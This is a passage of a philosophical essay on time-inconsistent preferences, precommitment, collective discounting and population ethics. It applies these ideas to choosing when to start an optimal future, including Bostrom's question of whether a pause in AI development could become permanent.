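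The argument also needs an extra assumption. The agent that always counts delays from year 0 uses the same hyperbolic weights but never reverses its plan, so the broker can't profit from it. To show that the weights are a mistake in themselves, a critic has to add that a rational agent must treat a ten-year delay the same way no matter when it chooses. This is time invariance, though Podgorski calls it "stationarity". The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends it by asking why the length of time someone has already lived should affect her concern for her future self. Podgorski answers that a pattern of concern can be permissible without any special reason in its favour.

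Podgorski suggests a better version, which depends only on what the agent thinks now. In year 0, the agent gives a good ten years away half the weight of an immediate one. If having this attitude commits the agent to endorsing the same attitude in year 30, the agent already has a problem in year 0, because the later attitude would lead it to abandon the better order. This resembles Kant's view that anyone who acts on a principle must be able to endorse everyone else acting on it.

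It is hard to say what "endorsing" means here. If it means believing that the attitude is rational, someone could have good evidence for that belief, such as the word of thoughtful experts, even if it were false. If it means wanting to have the attitude later, our agent doesn't endorse it, because in year 0 it wants the better order and so would like to be more patient in year 30 than it is now. Podgorski accepts that the argument needs another meaning, and it is hard to see what that would be.

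### Plans that come to nothing

An agent can defeat its own plans even when no broker is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns well but together serve them badly. The agent whose best date is always 15.6 years away has a severe form of this problem. It always prefers starting in 15.6 years to never starting, but it never starts because it keeps postponing the date.

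The agent with two orders has a less serious problem. When it takes the modest order in year 30, it gets what it then thinks best, and only its earlier self is disappointed. The charge of self-defeat is therefore much stronger against the agent that never starts, because that outcome disappoints it at every point when it chooses.

Shifting preferences don't always cause trouble, since even this agent would keep to its plan if the better order were good enough. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which people with changing tastes choose the same plan whether or not they foresee the change, and someone with constant tastes could have chosen that plan too.

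Other people also have to plan around the date. A town might need to spend ten years building schools that would be useful only under the better order, and it won't build them if it expects the agent to switch. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues that people can all do better if they treat shared rules as real limits on their choices than if they treat them as mere advice.

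This is a good reason to keep to an announced date, but keeping to it doesn't require unchanging preferences. A man who has promised to help a friend move on Saturday can do so even if he would now rather stay in bed. An agent can also be predictable without being consistent. Anyone who knows how our agent discounts can work out in year 0 that it will choose the modest order in year 30, and can build the right schools.

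Someone who insists on time consistency may also have to give up another property that many people would want. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, point out that standard models can't in general satisfy all three of the properties in the title. Besides time consistency, these are that an agent's dislike of risk should be separate from its dislike of delay, and that it shouldn't mind when a risk is resolved. For example, if a sealed envelope contains the result of a gamble and nobody can act on the result, the agent shouldn't care whether it opens the envelope today or in year 20.

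### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Strotz opens his paper with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up before they sail past the Sirens, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Odysseus expects to change his mind and plans around it, but there are other ways to deal with a foreseeable change.

Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* describes three kinds of agent. A naive agent does whatever looks best each time it chooses, without asking whether it will carry out the rest of its plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will follow. A resolute agent picks the best plan and carries it out because it resolved to, even if it would now prefer something else. The first two go back to Strotz and the economist Peter Hammond. McClennen added the third in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

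Hammond's example is a "potential addict" who would most like to try a drug and then stop. His second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to go on.

| Way of choosing | The potential addict | The agent whose best date is always 15.6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Tries the drug and becomes addicted | Keeps planning to start and never does |
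| Sophisticated | Never tries it | Never starts, unless it can bind itself |
| Resolute | Tries it and stops | Starts in year 15.6 |

The naive and sophisticated agents may both fail to start, but the naive one can lose more. Suppose preparing for each new date uses up 1 unit. The naive agent prepares to start in year 15.6. When the start is about seven years away, it decides that postponing is worth another unit, and it repeats this about every eight years forever. The sophisticated agent knows it won't start, so it doesn't prepare and loses no units.

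The resolute agent does best by the standards of year 0, but it isn't clear that it can keep its resolve. As Lotito explains McClennen's view, an agent can plausibly do so if giving up would be worse for both its earlier and its later self. The potential addict meets this condition if, after trying the drug, he would still rather stop than never have tried it. Our agent doesn't meet it, because when year 15.6 comes, starting is worth −3.3 units to it and never starting is worth nothing, so its later self gains by giving up.

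This would change if starting meant giving up 60 units instead of 70. The best date would then always be about 7.2 years ahead. The agent would value starting on that date at about 10.2 units when it made the plan and 6.7 units when the day came. At both times, it would do better by keeping the plan than by postponing forever, and resolve might be enough to make it start.

Even at a cost of 70, the agent objects to a start in year 15.6 for less than two and a half years of its history, though unfortunately that period includes the time when it has to act. It approves of the start until about 20 months beforehand. Within nine months after the start, the approaching benefit outweighs the cost, even if the agent still counts that past cost in full.

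### When to bind oneself

Binding gives an earlier self power over a later one, and it isn't obvious why the earlier self should have that power. Strotz thought it was not rational to follow an old plan merely because it used to be best, but that it was rational for a person to make sure that tomorrow he carries out today's wishes. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest always divides the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies. The brother in charge could tie up the money in an irrevocable trust, or be extra generous to his favourites while he still can, but he has no better claim than the next brother to decide what the family wants.

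Hedden goes further and holds, as Podgorski describes it, that whether someone is rational now depends only on her present state of mind, so what she thought last year matters no more than what her neighbour thinks. He supports this with a thought experiment about a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds a copy elsewhere. People disagree about whether the copy is the same person, but we don't seem to need the answer to judge whether the traveller and the copy are each behaving rationally.

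If Hedden is right, the agent in year 30 has no rational obligation to follow the plan it made in year 0. But the agent in year 0 is also not irrational to make that plan hard to abandon. Neither self has authority over the other, so it makes more sense to ask which of them is better placed to judge.

Strotz would trust someone in 1955 to weigh their interests in 1960 against those in 1970, because neither date was close enough to tempt them. He would therefore let people bind themselves if the arrangement began a couple of years later. He worried more about people who bind themselves to enjoy something at once, such as a man who sells himself into bondage. He noted that courts have typically refused to enforce many such contracts.

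Schelling describes a milder arrangement, "Christmas saving", in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*. Customers commit themselves to weekly bank deposits until November, so that they have money for Christmas. A customer who wants her money back in July hasn't shown that she was wrong to join. As Strotz says, if people never regretted committing themselves, there would have been no point in doing it.

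By this test, our agent may reasonably bind itself in year 0 to start in year 15.6, because the date is far away and the agent can predict that it will resist only when the sacrifice is close. But Strotz would allow this only if there were no risk or uncertainty.

Suppose the agent might discover before the start that the order will bring no benefit. If it has bound itself unconditionally, it must still give up the 70 units. A 10 per cent chance of this discovery lowers the value of binding, as the agent sees it in year 0, from 5.3 units to 2.1. If the chance is above 16 per cent, the agent does better not to bind itself.

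An escape clause would help. If the agent could cancel the start only after discovering that the order would fail, binding would be worth 4.8 units at a 10 per cent risk, and would still be worth something at much higher risks. But the agent shouldn't decide whether the clause applies, because just before the start, when the downsides of starting seem greatest, it will have a strong motive to look for evidence that the order might fail.

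Binding is harder to defend when the later self may have better values as well as better information. An earlier self is further from temptation, which helps it judge how long to wait but not what is just. A government that fixes a date because it expects its successors to lose their resolve may be protecting a good plan, but one that does so because its successors might conclude that the order is unfair to some of the people in it may be protecting its own mistake. Strotz saw a similar problem in whether a people should be free to vote itself into a dictatorship. One partial solution is to fix the date but let later people improve the order, though this won't help if they come to think that the order shouldn't start at all.

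### Being glad of the wrong date

Once the order has started, nobody can change the date, but people can still have opinions about it. Noah was born in year 10 because the agent waited until year 20. Looking back from year 50, he may think an earlier start would have been better, since Vera would have lived another 90 years instead of 10. He may also be glad the agent waited, because otherwise he would never have been born.

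He can regret the delay even though he could never have lived in a world without it, because people can regret things that had to be so. Parfit's example is the Pythagoreans, who wanted the square root of two to be a fraction and were sorry to learn that it wasn't.

Noah would be inconsistent if he thought the early date was both better and worse. But his gladness can be an attachment to his own life and the people in it, rather than a judgement about which date was better. Clare, who conceived a child when she should have waited two months, can think for the rest of her life that she chose badly and still be glad of the child she has.

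We could test whether Noah's attachment has affected his judgement by asking him to advise another world that faces the same choice. It hasn't if he tells its people to start early, but if he tells them to wait because waiting turned out so well for him, he has confused his attachment with his judgement.

A harder test would be to let Noah undo the delay. He could refuse and still believe that the early start was better, though a critic might doubt that he does. A parent who saves her own child instead of several strangers needn't believe that the strangers' deaths matter less, and Noah could refuse for a similar reason. Whether he would be justified depends on how much partiality morality allows.

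The same attachment can affect people who would have existed whichever date was chosen. Iris was 30 in year 0 and lost 160 units because of the delay. If she had a daughter in year 5, that daughter would probably not exist if the order had started at once, so Iris may be glad of a date that was worse for her. Leo, who would have been born only after an early start, would have been just as glad of the early date. Since most people will be attached to whichever date they get, an agent can't use their gladness to decide in advance which date to choose.

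#### Hardship that is already over

In hindsight, people can also misjudge the harms of a start. Parfit thought that most people are completely indifferent to their own past pain, unless the memory itself is painful, but would dread the same pain in the future. Dougherty argues in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015) that this bias towards the future leads people to regret choices they still think were right.

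His example is Victoria, who has to choose between an hour of sunbathing and an hour of mowing the lawn. Sunbathing would give her 10 units of pleasure. A tidy lawn is worth 15 units to her, but the unpleasantness of mowing would subtract 10, leaving 5, so she sunbathes. When the hour is over, she gives past pleasures and pains only a fifth of their earlier weight. Sunbathing now counts for 2 units and mowing for 13, so she wishes she had mowed the lawn.

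People in the endorsed order could make the same switch. Suppose starting the order in year 20 would cause a woman 70 units of hardship and improve her life after year 50 by 50 units. In year 20 she prefers to wait, because starting would leave her 20 units worse off. In year 50, if she discounts the past as Victoria does, the hardship counts for only 14 units, so she wishes the order had started in year 20. She has learned nothing new about the order, so her regret isn't evidence that waiting was a mistake.

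Dougherty reports that the philosopher David Brink criticises the bias for this kind of instability. Parfit's hospital patient, for example, would prefer the shorter operation while both were still ahead, but later hopes to have had the longer one because it would already be over. Dougherty also thinks the bias is irrational, but he admits that many people find this hard to accept. These people can't also say that changing one's preferences without learning anything is always a mistake.

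The bias is much weaker when the suffering is someone else's. Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of pain. The next day he learns that she has already suffered those months and died. Parfit thinks that he would still be greatly distressed, and that most people would be too. A survivor of the delay might therefore care little about her own past hard years but still grieve for Vera. Her grief is a better guide to the harm of waiting than her indifference to her own past, since it doesn't fade merely because the suffering is over.

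An agent might try to avoid all this by choosing the date it will regret least, but that could make its choice worse. Dougherty cites an argument by Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan that someone who is biased towards the future and wants to avoid regret will give up a large benefit now for a smaller one later, because she knows that once the large benefit is over, she will wish she still had the small one to look forward to. An agent that reasoned this way could turn down a good order today for a worse one in year 20.

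## Can successive decision-makers keep to one date?

One person can resolve to keep a date, but a start 40 years away usually depends on several people now and different people later. Such a group can abandon its date even if every member's preferences are consistent.

Suppose two people decide together and their views count equally. One discounts value at 1 per cent a year and the other at 5 per cent, compounded continuously. They can have a modest order worth 100 units in year 30 or a better one worth 125 in year 40. At 1 per cent, the ten-year delay reduces 125 units to 113, so the patient member always prefers the better order. At 5 per cent, it reduces them to 76, so the impatient member always prefers the modest one. Although neither changes their mind, the average of their valuations favours the better order in year 0 and the modest one by year 30.

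| Choice time | 100 in year 30 | 125 in year 40 | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 48.2 | 50.4 | Year 40 |
| Year 10 | 59.3 | 60.2 | Year 40 |
| Year 20 | 75.6 | 74.2 | Year 30 |
| Year 30 | 100 | 94.5 | Year 30 |

For immediate goods, the group's discount rate is 3 per cent, halfway between its two members' rates. But the impatient member gives a good 30 years away a weight of 0.22, against the patient member's 0.74, so the patient member has most of the influence over distant dates. The group's rate falls to 1.9 per cent at 30 years and 1.1 per cent at 100. As year 30 approaches, the impatient member's influence recovers, and in about year 15 the group switches to the modest order.

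Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that averaging has this effect whenever members agree about how good each year is but discount at different rates. If the members' yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weights follow the hyperbolic formula exactly, although no member discounts that way.

They also prove a more general result. Suppose a method of combining preferences is smooth and respects unanimity, meaning it ranks one future above another whenever every member does. If members discount differently, the method can be time consistent, as Jackson and Yariv define it, only if it follows one member and ignores the rest. This is because Koopmans's conditions allow only one constant discount rate, which can't represent two members who use different ones.

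Voting has a different problem. Suppose a third person joins who discounts at 15 per cent, and the group can also choose to start partially now and finish in year 20. The table shows how much each member values three invented options.

| Option | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 units in year 10 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 units now and 15 in year 20 | 16.3 | 9.5 | 4.7 |

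The second option beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, so whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer something else. According to *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of the paper, every voting method that doesn't simply follow one member leads to such cycles. But this result requires a wide range of options. If each option is a single good on a single date, a majority always sides with the member whose discount rate is in the middle. In the choice between 100 and 125 units, that member discounts at 5 per cent, so the three would vote for the modest order every time.

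### Keeping the weights from the first date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv conflate stationarity with time consistency. Jackson and Yariv's proof shows that a group with different discount rates can't satisfy stationarity. Concluding that the group will abandon its plans also requires time invariance, which Jackson and Yariv take for granted by using the same ranking at every choice time. A group that gives up time invariance can keep its plan.

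To keep to its original choice, the group has to reduce each member's weight over time at that member's own discount rate. If the two members start with equal weights, by year 30 the patient one has 77 per cent of the weight and the impatient one 23 per cent. The group then values the better order at about 104 units and still prefers it to the modest one. But if two new people with the same discount rates formed a group in year 30 and gave themselves equal weights, they would value the better order at only 94.5 units and start the modest one. Both groups face the same options and delays, but they choose differently because the first group set its equal weights 30 years earlier.

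The impatient member might object to losing influence, which would fall below 2 per cent by year 100. Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with an example in which a planner divides an inherited fortune equally between 60-year-old twins. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent much more of her share than her sister has. A planner who looked only at the future would split the remaining money equally again, giving some of the careful twin's savings to the impatient one. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because the impatient twin has already enjoyed spending her share.

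That defence is weaker for a start date. Both members of the group live through the same 30 years of the status quo, so the impatient one hasn't used up a share of anything. The better reason to keep the old weights is that both members accepted them in year 0, knowing how they would change.

Real groups may be more time consistent than Jackson and Yariv's experiments suggest. Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose on behalf of others who discounted at different rates. Three-quarters of these planners were more impatient about immediate rewards, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But Millner and Heal point out that each choice was made only once, so the experiments tested only stationarity. They also cite a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, which fits a model where members' weights change over time much better than one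 where the household has a single constant discount rate.

These arguments apply to a group whose members stay the same. When a government changes hands, there may be nobody left who insists on the old weights. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) lists political turnover as a separate cause of inconsistent policy. Millner and Heal imagine a nation that discovers enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the living citizens decide how much to extract, based on their own views of how much later people matter. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes this case better, because each generation counts time from its own present.

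### A date that is always 40 years away

A change of decision-makers could postpone a start forever. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that a temporary pause in AI development might become permanent. One cause he mentions is hyperbolic discounting. The other is turnover among decision-makers, which can prolong a pause even if everyone's preferences are consistent. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may gain by waiting for decades. By then, others will have replaced them and may have their own reasons for delay.

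Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone lives to exactly 80 under the status quo. Starting the order carries a fixed 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and otherwise gives each person another 1,000 years. A 40-year-old can expect 900 more years if the order starts now. If it starts just before she turns 80, she gets almost 40 safe years first, for a total of about 940. If it starts just after, she gets only 40. So she wants it to start just before her eightieth birthday, and she'll still want the same date when she is 60.

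| Choice time | Date wanted by people who are 40 at the time | Date wanted by people who were 40 in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 40 | Year 40 |
| Year 20 | Year 60 | Year 40 |
| Year 39 | Year 79 | Year 40 |

If the decision-makers are always 40 years old, they always want the optimal future to start 40 years later, so each new group postpones it. Everyone dies at 80 without seeing it, even though nobody ever changes their mind.

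Decision-makers who foresaw this could avoid it. If they expected nobody to start the order in the next 40 years, they would start it themselves, since 900 years is far better than 40. But if they expected a later group to start it within their own lifetimes, they would rather wait. The order may therefore never start if every group wrongly expects a later one to act.

The delay also depends on whose interests the people in charge consider. Suppose there is one person of each age from 0 to 79. If the order starts in a year instead of now, 79 people gain a safe year each, but the 79-year-old dies before it starts and loses about 900 years. Someone who gave everyone alive equal weight would start at once, whatever year it was.

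The example also assumes that nobody dies before 80, so a 40-year-old can wait without risk. If she had a 0.11 per cent chance of dying each year, that risk would cancel the benefit of waiting another year. Bostrom's figure for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries is about 0.07 per cent, not far below that. At the 2.5 per cent death rate in his main model, nobody would wait if the risk of starting stayed at 10 per cent. People might still wait for research to lower that risk, but each new group would then have less to gain from waiting. Endless delay therefore seems most likely if the risk of starting stops falling and the people in charge are unlikely to die soon.

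Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, because someone else would go ahead. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad freedom to choose the date.

### When new people start to count

The preferred date can also change because the agent starts to count more people. Suppose it considers only people alive when it chooses. One person is born each year, and everyone lives to 80 under any order. Each person gets 2 units a year under the status quo. In year 30, the agent can start a modest order worth 10 units a year, or it can continue the status quo until year 60 and then start a better order worth 30 units a year.

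| Choice time | Total gain from the modest order | Total gain from the better order | Preferred start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10,200 | 5,880 | Year 30 |
| Year 30 | 25,920 | 35,700 | Year 60 |

Among people alive in year 0, only those under 20 will live past year 60, so the better order does little for the people who count. By year 30, everyone under 50 will live past year 60. The agent switches to the later date in year 14, although it has learned nothing new and could have predicted every birth.

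The narrow view would prevent this switch, because it counts children born before the two plans diverge in year 30. The agent would choose year 60 in year 0 and still prefer it in year 30.

Ignoring predictable births leads to odd results in ordinary life too. In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, someone writes a kindergarten curriculum that takes six years to reach the classroom. Most of the pupils who benefit are five, so they did not exist when she wrote it. A friend who thinks that only existing people have interests tells her to write a second-grade curriculum instead, because the pupils who will use it have already been born.

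#### Can someone exploit these views?

The agent in the last example would pay in year 0 to move the start from year 60 to year 30, then pay in year 30 to move it back to year 60, like the agent that paid the broker twice.

In *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Shah (2022) makes a related argument about the common intuition that we should make people happy but needn't make happy people, a slogan Thornley traces to the philosopher Jan Narveson. The broker's two trades are an example of a money pump.

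In Shah's version, Alice doesn't exist at first. Someone with the intuition accepts one cent to bring her into existence with a slightly happy life, since that seems neutral. Once Alice is going to exist, making her very happy seems worth a dollar, so he pays it. He then accepts another cent to return to the world where she never exists, because that also seems neutral. He has lost 98 cents, and nothing else has changed. Giving the happiness of possible people a tenth of the usual weight doesn't solve the problem, since different prices would produce the same loop.

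Many versions of the view avoid these particular trades. Someone who counts only present people won't pay the dollar, because Alice doesn't exist yet. Someone who objects to leaving a person worse off than she could have been won't accept the first cent, because a slightly happy Alice could have been very happy. Shah agrees that philosophers' views often avoid the trades, and says he is arguing against the intuition most people start with.

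The first of these replies depends on when the offers come. If the second offer comes after Alice is born, someone who counts only present people will pay the dollar. He can't complete the loop after that, because nobody can make it true that she never existed. But he ends up 99 cents poorer than if he had refused the first trade, and before her birth he saw no benefit in creating her that would offset the loss. If he can predict the second offer, he should refuse the first.

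He could also avoid the loop by choosing a complete plan at the start. Shah accepts that this works but says such plans have other problems. A complete plan for a start date would also require later decision-makers to follow it after new people had begun to count.

Another option is to count only the people who will actually exist. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, notes that this can lead to "normative variance", where what we ought to do can depend on what we do. This happens in the earlier example of Vera, Iris, Leo and Noah if we give never existing a value of zero. If the order starts late, Noah exists and gains 1,520 units, while Vera and Iris lose 1,040 between them, so the late start looks better. If it starts early, Leo exists instead of Noah and all three actual people gain, so the early start looks better. The agent would approve of whichever date it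 chose, so this approach doesn't help it choose.

### Three ways to hold a date

The simplest remedy is to fix a date that later decision-makers can't easily change. In the example where people live to 80, a law could set the start just before year 40. The 40-year-olds in charge then would lose only about 4 per cent of their expected remaining years by obeying it, so even a fairly weak obstacle might stop them from repealing it. But the date would suit the people who were 40 when they passed the law, and everyone who was older at that time would die before the start.

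A rule tied to conditions, unlike a fixed date, can respond to new evidence. Bostrom says allowing deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but precise and sensible standards could be hard to write. The exact threshold matters a great deal because, if the risk is fixed at 10 per cent, lowering the maximum allowed from 10 to 9 per cent would turn an immediate start into a permanent ban. As with an escape clause, people who benefit from delay shouldn't judge whether the order meets the standard.

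The third remedy is to count future people from the start. For the oil example, Millner and Heal describe a measure that adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone ever born, with weights that don't change. It is time consistent because births never add anyone who wasn't already counted. In the choice between years 30 and 60, waiting loses 19,200 units and then gains 1,600 a year, so the better order makes up the loss within 12 years. The comparison is the same in year 0 and year 30.

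This remedy deals with the cause of the change, but people would have to agree on the weights and set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter, which Millner and Heal think is unlikely. They would also have to decide how to count people whose existence depends on the date. Broome argues in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that practical decisions almost always ignore changes in population and that this is a mistake. To correct it, people would have to settle the disputes about population ethics that they could avoid with a fixed date or a safety standard.

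If no date can stay the best for every group, the groups might still agree on one that none of them has to reject. *Time consistent institutional design* suggests looking for a plan that no other plan dominates at any choice time, even if it is never the best. Suppose one date dominates another when it is better for everyone alive. In the example with one person of each age, no other date dominates a start in year 20 whenever the question comes up, because year 20 is the best date for the person who turns 80 a year later. Never starting is dominated, since everyone would do better if the order started at once. But a start in year 10 or year 30 is also undominated, so the groups would still need another way to choose among them.
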